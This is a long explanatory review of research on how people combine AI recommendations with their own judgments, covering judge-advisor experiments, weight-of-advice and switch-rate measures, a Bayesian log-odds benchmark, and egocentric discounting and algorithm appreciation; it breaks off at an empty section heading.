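# How people weight AI advice at different displayed confidence levels, and the models that predict it

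## A person, an AI's advice and two levels of confidence

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Developers have built such systems for clinical diagnosis, finance and court decisions, as Steyvers and Kumar (2024) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Most AI systems can also calculate how likely a recommendation is to be right, and an interface can show that figure beside it. The person usually has their own view and some sense of how far to trust it. Researchers study how people combine the AI's advice with their own view, and how well they do it.

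The standard experiment is older than the AI systems. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) studied people who take advice from other people. They called the person who decides "the judge" and the person who only offers an opinion "the advisor". For example, a patient who hears a doctor's opinion and then decides alone is a judge, and the doctor is the advisor. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, Sniezek and Buckley objected that existing research did not cover this arrangement, because studies of group decisions treated the members as equal partners and studies of individual decisions left out the interaction with other people.

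In the judge-advisor setting, a person usually gives an independent initial answer, receives advice, and then has sole control over the final answer. The task may be to estimate a quantity, such as a product's sales, or to choose among fixed options. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, calls these judgment tasks and choice tasks. An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, but a choice can only change or stay the same, so researchers who want to detect smaller shifts must also ask how confident the person is.

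*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical behavioural study, the participant works alone, decides within minutes and sees an anonymous stranger's opinion without having asked for it. Treffenstädt notes that in many experiments the advisor is only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. Treffenstädt also cites a 2004 objection by Sniezek and two co-authors that such designs miss how advisors and the people they advise react to one another. The objection has less force for research on AI, at least where the system gives one recommendation with no further exchange, and replacing the stranger's number with a model's output changes little in the procedure.

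Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, use the research on human advisors to organise 120 articles on AI advice. They cover only AI that gives input and leaves the action to the person, which excludes systems that act on their own until someone overrides them. Tsuchiya and Baba's (2026) experiment, in *More Isn't Always Better*, follows the old procedure closely. Its 348 participants read short profiles and made binary predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, read a prediction and a brief explanation from one or more AIs, and then predicted and rated again. The researchers chose AI models that were right exactly 70% of the time, on tasks where people alone are right 60–70% of the time, so neither always accepting nor always rejecting the advice was obviously sensible.

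### Answering first, or seeing the advice at once

Experiments of this kind are sequential: the person answers first and then sees the advice. Much software is concurrent, showing the advice together with the problem to save time. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, explain that if the AI recommends B and the person answers B in a concurrent design, the researcher can't tell whether the person changed their mind or would have chosen B anyway. A sequential experiment records the initial answer, so the researcher can count switches and measure how far an estimate moved towards the advice (the weight of advice). Some people would revise their answer on a second look even without advice, and finding out how many requires a comparison group that answers twice unaided.

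A concurrent experiment can still measure how accurate people are when they use the AI as they would at work. If it includes some trials without the AI, it can also measure the average gain in accuracy from using it. Measuring how much each person relies on the AI takes more inference. Tejeda and colleagues alternated blocks of trials with and without assistance and fitted a model to estimate what each person would probably have answered alone.

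Asking people for their own answer first, as the sequential form does, may change how they treat the advice. Yaniv (2012) distinguishes people who revise an opinion they already hold from people who start with almost no opinion and combine what others tell them, and suggests that the two groups may use advice differently. The experiments on timing have produced conflicting results.

Tejeda and colleagues tested both forms on the same task, sorting noisy pictures into 16 categories with help from one of three image classifiers. Sixty people took part in the concurrent version and 75 in the sequential one. Assisted accuracy with the weakest, middle and strongest classifier was 57%, 62% and 68% in the concurrent form, and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential form. The statistical tests gave no evidence of a difference between the two forms.

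*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found a large difference between giving people AI advice from the start and letting them answer alone first. Its 130 participants tried the bat-and-ball and Monty Hall problems. Average scores were 33% with no AI, 49% with ChatGPT available from the start (the concurrent group), and 67% when participants first had the chance to answer alone (the sequential group). But the AI's answers were always correct, and participants saw them only if they clicked on a ready-made prompt. The 41 people in the concurrent group opened 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never saw any advice, while the 39 in the sequential group opened 52. A good part of the gap may therefore come from how often people consulted the AI, a difference that can't arise in an experiment that shows everyone the advice. The initial answer was also optional, which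 makes this a looser version of the sequential format than most.

Joaquin (2023) found an effect in the other direction in a study of financial decisions. People who received algorithmic advice before deciding under-reacted to new information less than people who received it after an initial decision. This would be expected if committing to an answer makes it harder to change. Results from three different tasks cannot settle the matter, but measuring how far people move after answering first may underestimate how far they would move if they had the advice from the start.

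### Confidence and calibration

All of this work uses two quantities. *Displayed confidence* is the probability or certainty label the person sees beside the AI's recommendation. *Self-confidence* is how likely the person thinks it is that their own initial answer is right. Both have to be compared with outcomes to see whether they reflect accuracy.

Suppose a person answers 100 two-way questions and reports 80% confidence in every answer. If 80 of the answers are right, the person is *calibrated* at that level, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If only 65 are right, the person is overconfident, and their "80%" should get the same weight as "65%" from a calibrated person. We can check an AI the same way, for example by calculating what share of the recommendations it displayed with 65% confidence were correct.

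Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. An AI that shows 55% confidence on every two-way question and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. A person who could correct for exaggerated confidence would much rather have an AI that shows 99% and is right 85% of the time, even though it is badly calibrated.

Ruscio (2000), writing on clinical prediction, reports that human judges are usually more confident than their accuracy merits, and that both they and others often mistake this confidence for a sign of accuracy. Many experiments can't be used to check this directly because they don't ask participants for a probability. Tsuchiya and Baba used a seven-point scale. Tejeda and colleagues asked for low, medium or high confidence, and displayed the classifier's own confidence as darker or lighter shading over the possible categories. A rating of six out of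 seven can be compared with an AI's 85% confidence only after the researcher has found out how often answers rated six are right.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Judging that someone moved too little requires a standard for how far they should have moved. One standard is how far a Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, would move. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. A person is 80% sure of A, and the AI recommends B with a displayed confidence of 65%.

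The convenient scale for this is *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so on the logarithmic scale they simply add:

log-odds of B = log-odds of B from the person + log-odds of B from the AI

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. The person's 80% for A means 20% for B, which has log-odds of −1.386. The AI's 65% for B has log-odds of +0.619. The sum is −0.767, which converts back to a probability of about 32% for B. If the AI had shown 85%, its log-odds would have been +1.735, the sum about +0.35, and the probability of B about 59%.

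Counting cases gives the same result. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such questions, A is correct in 500 and B in 500. The person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 65% of the time.

- Where A is correct, the person picks A in 400 cases, and the AI wrongly recommends B in 35% of those, or 140.
- Where B is correct, the person wrongly picks A in 100 cases, and the AI rightly recommends B in 65 of them.

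The person therefore faces this disagreement 205 times, and B is correct in 65 of those cases, or 32%. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the counts become 60 and 85, so B is correct in 85 of 145 cases, or 59%.

Under these conditions, the person should switch to B whenever the AI's displayed confidence exceeds their own, which is 80% here. If the displayed confidence is lower, they should keep A but become less sure of it. For example, when the AI displays 65%, the probability that A is correct falls from 80% to 68%. Someone who keeps A and still reports 80% has made the right choice but ignored the advice, which can't be detected by counting switches alone.

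A plain average of the two opinions would instead give B about 43% in the first case and 53% in the second. Kämmer and colleagues mention this equal weighting as a common benchmark in advice research, and it is often reasonable for estimates of a quantity. It goes more clearly wrong with probabilities when the person and the AI agree. If the person is 80% sure of A and the AI shows 65% for A, adding log-odds gives 88%, but the average is about 73%, so the AI's support would leave the person less sure than before.

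### What the benchmark assumes

The figures of 32% and 59% hold only if A and B start out equally likely, the person and the AI are both calibrated, and their errors are independent. Errors are independent if, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing whether the person got it wrong doesn't help predict whether the AI did. The table shows the probability of B when one of these conditions changes, for a person who reports being 80% sure of A.

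| Situation | AI shows 65% for B | AI shows 85% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both calibrated, errors independent, even starting odds | 32% | 59% |
| The person's "80%" answers are right only 65% of the time | 50% | 75% |
| The AI's answers are right only 55% and 70% of the time | 23% | 37% |
| The AI's probability already reflects everything the person knows | 65% | 85% |
| The person's probability already reflects everything behind the AI's answer | 20% | 20% |
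| A is correct in 70% of such questions, and both parties have allowed for that | 52% | 77% |

Ordinary overconfidence is enough to turn a case where the person should clearly keep A into a coin-flip. Shared evidence can distort the result more, in either direction. If the person and the AI have drawn on the same facts, adding their log-odds counts those facts twice. The last row reflects similar double counting. When one answer is more common from the start, each opinion already includes that base rate, so its log-odds must be subtracted once from the sum.

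The independence between people and AI systems in experiments is partly an artefact of the laboratory. Steyvers and Kumar observe that many studies use simulated AIs with preset accuracy, which leave out the correlation that exists, to some degree, between real systems' predictions and human ones. They explain that when this correlation is low, combining a person and an AI can beat the better of the two even if their accuracy differs widely, but that the difference has to be smaller as the correlation rises. A participant who discounts an AI because it seems to know only what they know is applying the fifth row of the table, and may be right to. Before calling that participant biased, a researcher has to show that the AI's errors were independent of the participant's, or measure the overlap and correct the benchmark for it.

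### What people do, what they should do, and what to show them

Experiments can measure how people use advice, for example by the share of disagreements in which they switch to the AI's answer, but how people should use it depends on the benchmark and its assumptions. Steyvers and Kumar suggest comparing people's final decisions with a statistical combination of the independent human and AI answers. If the combination does no better than the AI alone, the person had nothing to add. If the combination does better than the AI alone but the person's final decisions do not, the person used the advice poorly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) identifies a weakness in having people decide after seeing the AI's output, because they then have to tell good advice from bad. It favours having the person and the AI first judge each case independently.

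What to show people is a design question, and the answer depends on the other two questions. Suppose a person gives the AI's log-odds only half their proper weight. If the AI displays 85% confidence in B, this person ends up 37% confident in B, well below the benchmark's 59%. A designer who knew this could bring them to 59% by displaying 97%. But the display would then no longer be calibrated, and a second person who gave it full weight would end up at 89%.

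## Weight of advice and switch rate: how reliance is measured

When the answer is a quantity, researchers usually measure reliance by the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The formula goes back to Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, applied it to guesses at historical dates. Thirty students answered 15 questions, then saw each question again beside their own first answer and another student's. In the sample question, the person has dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the advisor says 1830. If the person's final answer is 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years:

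(1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75 = 0.27

Someone who stays at 1905 gets a weight of 0, someone who adopts 1830 gets 1, and someone who moves halfway gets 0.5. The units cancel, so a researcher can average weights across questions about dates, prices and distances. The mean weight in this experiment was also 0.27.

The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight in the example would have been 0.48. Yaniv calculated the best weight for every answer in the experiment, and the average was 0.44, well above the weight the students gave the advice.

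### Where the formula breaks down

The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the advisor had said 1903, a person who moved by one year would get a weight of 0.5, and a person who rounded their answer to 1900 would get 2.5. If the advisor had also said 1905, the formula would divide by zero.

People may also see no reason to react to such a small difference. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, let people choose how coarsely to answer factual questions, such as by year, decade or century. They found that people's errors were roughly as large as the ranges they chose, though the experiments involved no advice. Someone who means "around the first decade of the century" would see an advisor's answer of 1903 as agreement.

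Researchers have long claimed that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own view. Yaniv found this decline by sorting advice into near, intermediate and far. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) argued that such broad categories could hide lower weights at very short distances. They varied the distance more finely in six experiments and found low weights for both the nearest and the furthest advice. The weights for near advice were low largely because people who received it were much more likely to keep their initial answer.

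They also found that the absolute movement kept growing with distance, which is compatible with a falling weight. For example, someone who moves 3 years towards advice 10 years away, and 12 years towards advice 60 years away, has given the advice weights of 0.3 and 0.2.

A final estimate can also fall outside the interval between the initial estimate and the advice. In the Suez example, a final answer of 1910 gives a weight of −0.07, and a final answer of 1820 gives 1.13. In Yaniv's first study, fewer than 5% of final estimates fell outside the interval. Researchers often truncate the weights to the range from 0 to 1, which turns −0.07 into 0 and 1.13 into 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that setting negative weights to zero biases the average towards showing that people take advice, although they expect the effect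 to be small in most studies.

Setting negative weights to zero biases the average upward, and the bias can be substantial when the advice is close to the initial estimate. Suppose people ignore the advice but still revise their estimates by 5 units, half of them toward the advice and half away from it. If the advice is 20 units away, their weights are 0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero. Truncation raises that average to 0.125. If the advice is only 10 units away, the truncated average is 0.25, which looks like moderate reliance even though everyone ignored the advice.

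Advice can also make people more confident without moving their estimates. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, the closer the advice was to the initial estimate, the more it raised people's confidence in their final one. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a high-quality advisor largely agreed with someone, the person's best guess changed little but their confidence rose significantly. The weight of advice measures only the change in the best guess, so it misses this rise in confidence. Since people tend to be overconfident already, such agreement can leave them more overconfident and no more accurate.

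The formula is a poor fit when the estimate is itself a probability, because truncation can make a perfect response look like ignoring the AI or fully adopting its figure. In the earlier example, where the person is 80% sure of A and the AI displays 65% for A, the Bayesian benchmark is 88%. A person who reached it would have moved away from the AI's figure, so their weight of advice would be about −0.5, truncated to 0. If the AI instead displayed 85% for A, the benchmark would be 96%, and the weight of a person who reached it would be just over 3, truncated to 1.

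When the person and the AI disagree, the formula at least gives sensible values, but the right weight still depends on the displayed confidence. If the AI recommends B, the same person should give it a weight of about 0.26 when it displays 65% confidence and 0.59 at 85%. Measuring the shift in log-odds avoids both problems, because under the benchmark's assumptions the AI's recommendation should change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the person believed first.

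### What an average hides

Many papers report only the mean weight. The mean can be 0.4 even if few people move 40% of the way toward the advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people who revise an estimate tend either to choose between their own figure and the other person's or to average the two. Yaniv's data had a similar spread. Of the 450 answers, 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more, and only 20% were near the middle.

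The table compares three invented groups of ten people. Everyone starts with an estimate of 90 and receives advice of 115.

| What the ten people do | Mean weight | Mean error if the truth is 100 | Mean error if the truth is 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten move 40% of the way | 0.4 | 0 | 30 |
| Four ignore the advice, four average, two adopt it | 0.4 | 8 | 30 |
| Six ignore the advice, four adopt it | 0.4 | 12 | 30 |

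If the truth lies between the estimate and the advice, their errors have opposite signs, and a compromise cancels some of the error. People who choose one or the other don't get this benefit, so the three groups differ in accuracy even though their mean weights are identical. If both figures are too low, the mix of strategies doesn't affect the average error. The mean also predicts individuals badly. In the third group, a forecast that each person will move 40% of the way toward the advice is wrong for everyone.

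Such a mixture may come from people with different habits, or from people who each ignore the advice on some questions and adopt it on others. Telling these two cases apart requires many answers from each person.

Populations can also differ in average reliance because one uses a particular strategy more often. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* compared participants in China and Germany and found that the Chinese participants relied more on advice, though still too little. They relied more on it because they more often averaged the advisor's judgment with their own. A reader who saw only the two means might have thought that every Chinese participant moved slightly further toward the advice.

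### Modelling the three responses separately

The *dual hurdle model* estimates the mix directly. Himmelstein developed it, and *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) summarises how it works. In a hurdle model, one part predicts whether an outcome leaves a boundary value, and another predicts its size if it does. This model is called "dual" because the weight of advice has two boundaries, 0 and 1.

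In the first stage, the person declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or compromises. The model gives each response a probability:

P(decline) = exp(a) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(adopt) = exp(b) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

Here *a* and *b* are weighted sums of features the researcher thinks may matter, such as the distance between the advice and the initial estimate. The researcher fits the weights to the data separately for *a* and *b*, so a feature can make people less likely to decline without making them more likely to adopt.

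The second stage applies only to people who compromise. It models their weights with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. One equation predicts the average weight, and another predicts how tightly the weights cluster around that average.

With *a* = 0 and *b* = −0.69, the probabilities are 40% for declining, 20% for adopting and 40% for compromising. If people who compromise move halfway on average, the mean weight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, as in the second group in the table. A new display could raise the mean to 0.45 in different ways. A quarter of the people who used to decline might now compromise, or just as many might decline as before while those who compromise move 62.5% of the way. Only the first result would satisfy a designer who wants to reach people who ignore the AI, but the mean is the same in both cases.

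Himmelstein and Budescu used the model to reanalyse three earlier data sets. In the data from Schultze and colleagues, the low weight for near advice came from the first stage, where people more often declined it outright. The general tilt towards their own opinion came from the second stage, where people who compromised stayed closer to their own figure. In data that Logg and colleagues published in 2019, participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people. This difference came from the first stage rather than the compromises, as both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt the algorithm's figure outright.

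In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues also found in two preregistered studies that people gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. If this too reflects people adopting the advice outright, a higher average weight for AI advice would mean that more people had stopped using their own estimate, which is a worry when the AI is wrong.

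The model cannot represent people who move away from the advice or beyond it, so a researcher has to truncate or discard those answers first. It treats a change from 1905 to 1904 as a compromise, though the person has almost entirely declined the advice. Its "decline" category also combines people who never considered the advice with people who read it, felt confirmed and became more confident. The activation-integration model also distinguishes between whether people move and how far they move, but it counts a change in confidence as movement.

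Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026) applied the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Overall, people most often compromised by moving part of the way toward the advice, and they relatively rarely adopted it in full. But responses varied a great deal across both studies and participants, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. These results partly support the usual view that people compromise, but they are also good reason not to assume it in any particular experiment.

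### How much weight people give on average

The largest summary of mean weights, a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, combined 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice (95% confidence interval 37% to 42%). This is somewhat more than the 20–30% in Harvey and Fischer's original experiment.

The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people barely distinguish a poor advisor from an unknown one, but their evidence is mixed, because they did find a difference between the two in their model with several predictors (p = 0.037). The type of question also mattered. With a neutral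 description, people moved 35% of the way on questions with an objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts.

Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, a sensible weight if the person and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent. By that standard, people show *egocentric discounting*, meaning they give their own opinion more weight than its relative accuracy warrants, perhaps because they know their own reasons better than the advisor's. The 48% for high-quality advisors is close to ideal only if the advisor is no more accurate than the person. If the advisor is an expert, the right weight may be 70% or 80%, and people may fall further short with experts than with strangers.

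The three averages may also be too high, because small studies with low weights seem to be missing from the literature. A standard correction for this lowers the averages to 29%, 36% and 41%, with the largest drop for high-quality advisors. However, a formal test within each group did not find significant bias.

Results also varied far more than chance would explain, with sampling error accounting for less than 1% of the variance. The remaining variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 between experimental conditions, so about a third of them would have a true mean weight below 0.23 or above 0.55. A designer who assumed the overall mean of 0.39 for a new interface could easily be far off.

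The meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether people respond to how good the advice is or only to how good it sounds. Actual accuracy predicted the weight people gave advice when Bailey and colleagues tested it alone, but they could code it for only 35% of the effects and left it out of the combined model. Too few studies had recorded the advisor's confidence for them to examine its effect. The averages therefore give a rough baseline for how far people move toward advice, but they can't be used to estimate how that changes when displayed confidence rises from 65% to 85%.

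### Switch rate

Bailey and colleagues also left out choices between distinct options, where the weight of advice has no meaning. For these tasks, researchers can use the *switch rate*, which is the share of initial disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

Counting how often the final answer matches the AI's recommendation can overstate reliance, because people often match it without relying on it. For example, suppose a person and an AI answer 200 two-way questions. If the person alone is right 65% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, many of their answers will match even if the person never sees the AI's advice.

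| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 91 | 39 |
| Person wrong at first | 49 | 21 |

When a question has only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer. The two therefore agree from the start on the 91 questions both get right and the 21 both get wrong, which is 112 of 200, or 56%. Someone who never looked at the advice would still match the AI that often. If the person switches to the AI's answer on 22 of the 88 disagreements, the switch rate is 25%, but the final agreement is 134 out of 200, or 67%. A report that people "followed the AI in 67% of cases" would make fairly modest reliance look heavy.

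Agreement alone can even rank people's reliance in the wrong order. On easier questions, where the person and the AI are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% before any advice appears, and on more if they tend to make the same errors. A person who ignores the AI on these questions therefore matches it more often than the person who switched a quarter of the time on the harder ones.

The switch rate avoids this by counting only the cases where the participant's initial answer differs from the AI's, but this makes the sample smaller. On the easier questions, only 18% of cases are disagreements, so a participant who answers 30 of them provides about five usable cases. One more switch would then raise that participant's rate by 20 percentage points. Estimates for individuals are therefore unreliable, even if the average over hundreds of participants is precise.

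The remaining cases are also unusual. In the table, the person is right on 65% of all questions but on only 39 of the 88 disagreements, or 44%. Two AI systems with different errors will disagree with people on different questions, so their switch rates may differ mostly because of the questions rather than trust. A comparison of two confidence displays is cleaner if both groups see the same recommendations on the same questions.

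When a question has only two options, anyone who initially disagrees with the AI and then changes their answer must choose the AI's, so a person who merely had second thoughts counts as having switched to the AI. With four options, some of those people would pick a third answer and would not count as switching. A comparison group that answers twice without advice is therefore especially useful for two-option tasks.

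A high switch rate is also not evidence of good judgment. The person in the table starts with 130 correct answers out of 200 and switches 22 times, a switch rate of 25%. If all 22 switches are on questions where the AI is right, the total rises to 152, or 76%. If they are all on questions where the AI is wrong, it drops to 108, or 54%. If the person switches without regard to who is right, accuracy rises only to about 66%. An easy fix is to report the switch rate separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, which shows whether people can tell when to follow the AI.

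## Egocentric discounting: why people favour their own view

On average, people move 39% of the way towards the advice they receive. This is an error only if the advice deserved more weight, which depends on how accurate it was and how much it repeated what the person already knew.

### When a low weight is a mistake

For estimates of a quantity, a standard formula gives the weight that minimises the final error. Suppose neither the person nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low. Let *p* be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's errors, *a* the typical size of the advisor's, and *r* the correlation between them. Then:

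best weight = (p² − r·p·a) / (p² + a² − 2·r·p·a)

The table applies this to a person whose typical error is 10 units.

| Advisor's typical error | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12.5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

A weight of 0.39 is therefore right for an independent advisor whose errors are a quarter larger than the person's. It is too high if that advisor's errors resemble the person's, and far too low for a slightly better advisor. With equally accurate partners, the best weight stays at one half, but the benefit of averaging shrinks as their errors become more alike, as *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) also points out. Averaging cuts the typical error from 10 to 7.1 if the errors are independent, but only to 9.5 if they correlate at 0.8.

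When a person and an AI rely on overlapping evidence, giving the AI too little weight can make the person's conclusion more accurate. Suppose both have read the same evidence and each is 75% sure of A. The right conclusion is still 75%. If the person treats the two opinions as independent and adds the log-odds in full, they end up at 90%. If they make the same mistake but give the AI only a quarter of its weight, they end up at 80%, which is closer.

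Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model in which the effect of AI assistance depends partly on what the AI adds to the person's own information. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) concludes that designers should aim for the level of trust that makes decisions most accurate, which may be less than full trust. It also suggests training the AI to provide information people lack, since less overlap can improve joint accuracy even if the AI itself gets no better.

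### The founding experiments

Harvey and Fischer (1997) had participants learn to predict a quantity from several cues, and offered them advice from people with more or less training. Participants typically moved only 20–30% of the way towards the advice. They gave more weight to advisors with more expertise, but also moved a little towards advisors who knew less than they did. Harvey and Fischer suggested that people move towards advice not only to be more accurate, but also because they dislike rejecting help and sometimes want to share responsibility for a decision.

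The term "egocentric discounting" comes from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Three studies measured the weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also formed a view of each advisor quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

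In the later experiment on historical dates, Yaniv found that participants gave the advice much less weight than it deserved, which is better evidence that such low weights are a mistake. More knowledgeable participants discounted the advice more. Some of this was sensible, because another student's guess is worth less to someone who knows the subject.

### Rival explanations

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advisor's. Someone who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember the half-facts that led to that date, but sees only a number when the advisor says 1830. If this is right, people who have no answer of their own should not be biased. Yaniv later found that people who had formed no first opinion weighted other people's opinions without bias and were more accurate. But this result also fits anchoring, in which people start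 from their first answer and adjust too little.

Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2018), in *Vigilant Conservatism in Evaluating Communicated Information*, tested the first explanation. Participants answered questions, then saw their own answer beside another participant's and could revise. On some questions the experimenters had secretly swapped the two, so the "advice" was the participant's own answer. Any reasons the participant had for that answer should have favoured the advice. Across four experiments, participants instead favoured whichever answer they believed was theirs.

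Participants might have made up reasons on the spot for the answer labelled as their own. Time pressure should make that harder, but it did not reduce the bias. The swap also counts against anchoring as an explanation, at least if the anchor is the answer a person actually produced. The experiment does not rule out anchoring entirely, because an answer displayed as "yours" could act as a new anchor.

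In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with no hidden reasons. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red and earned more for closer guesses. They had two sets of random draws, each of one, five or nine balls. In some rounds they made both sets themselves, and in others a partner made one of them. A red ball is equally good evidence whoever draws it, so participants should have given their partner's draws as much weight as their own.

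| How participants learned the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face discussion | 54% |
| The experimenter told them | 87% |
| The experimenter told them, then they discussed it | 46% |
| They sat beside the partner and watched | 41% |
| Online, after clicking to make their own draws | 17–19% |
| Online, with no click needed for their own draws | 4% |

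The first four results come from experiments with 500 and 292 people in Chennai, India, and the last two from an experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States. The 4% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taking an action to get the information, even just clicking a button, seems to make people treat it as better evidence.

These results weaken another popular explanation, that people think they are better judges than others, because drawing balls from an urn takes no skill. Anchoring on whatever came first is also not enough to explain the results, since the online experiment randomised whether people saw their own draws or their partner's first.

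People rate themselves above their peers, and this may add to the discounting when judgment matters. In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), one group rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86 on average, and another group rated their confidence in another person's estimate at 2.53. Both groups rated an algorithm's estimate much higher, at about 3.8, so belief in one's own superiority can't easily explain why people also discount algorithms.

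Egocentric discounting may also reflect a more general caution about advice. A comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* suggests that evolution favoured people who gave extra weight to their own beliefs, because other people may try to mislead them. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that participants bring habits from a world where being too trusting can be very harmful. Trouche and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. It is hard to test because it predicts that people will discount advice even when the experiment gives them no reason to distrust it.

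Several of these causes probably operate together. The gap in the online urn experiment is fairly small, so a preference for information people gathered themselves may explain only part of the discounting in ordinary studies, where people also know little about the advisor's reasons or ability. Asking people why they discount advice is unlikely to identify the causes, because they may not notice that they do it. In the online experiment, the 77% of participants who reported treating both sets of draws the same still responded 15% less to their partner's.

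### Human advice and AI advice

People could discount AI advice more than human advice because an algorithm's reasons are often even harder to see than a person's, or less because they may think the algorithm more competent. Logg and colleagues tested this by giving participants identical numerical advice and changing only its stated source. The advice was good, usually an average of many earlier participants' estimates.

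| Task | Weight when described as human | Weight when described as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting a song's chart position | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing weight again, with another participant as the human advisor | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues call this "algorithm appreciation", and it surprised specialists. The 119 researchers who read the materials for the attraction task predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

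Researchers expected the opposite partly because of earlier work on "algorithm aversion". In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even when the alternative was a less accurate human forecaster. But those people had seen the algorithm's results and were choosing between two sources of estimates, whereas Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards a single piece of advice and gave them no feedback on its accuracy. The two findings are compatible, and users who regularly see a product's errors may give its advice less weight than these experiments suggest.

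Choosing an advisor is also different from using its advice. When participants had to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. They chose before they had an answer of their own to defend. In the advice experiments, people who had already answered moved at most halfway towards the algorithm's answer. The tasks and descriptions differed, so the comparison is rough. But Himmelstein and Budescu likewise reported in 2023 that a preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether or how people used them.

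People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underweight it by more. In a final experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314. The right weight for the single person's advice was about 0.5, but people gave it 0.24. The right weight for the algorithm's advice was almost 1, since one more guess adds next to nothing to an average of 314, but people gave it 0.34. The shortfall was about 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

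Given this result, the question "Do people discount AI advice more than human advice?" is ambiguous. People discount AI advice less when the two are equally good and only the label differs. They can discount it more when the AI is much better, because the weight they give its advice rises much more slowly than its accuracy.

#### Experienced forecasters

Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed a person's weight and forecast one business and two political events, before and after receiving advice. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either.

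An expert may have good reason to ignore advice, so whether ignoring it was a mistake depends on accuracy. The professionals and the online participants forecast about equally well after advice attributed to people, but the online participants forecast better after advice attributed to an algorithm, when the professionals had mostly kept their own views.

This is weak evidence that experts discount advice wrongly. Accuracy depended on only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly off. It gave a 12% chance of new sanctions over a cyberattack, but the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The professionals were also older than the online group and almost all men, so the groups differed in more than expertise.

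#### Whether people move, and how far

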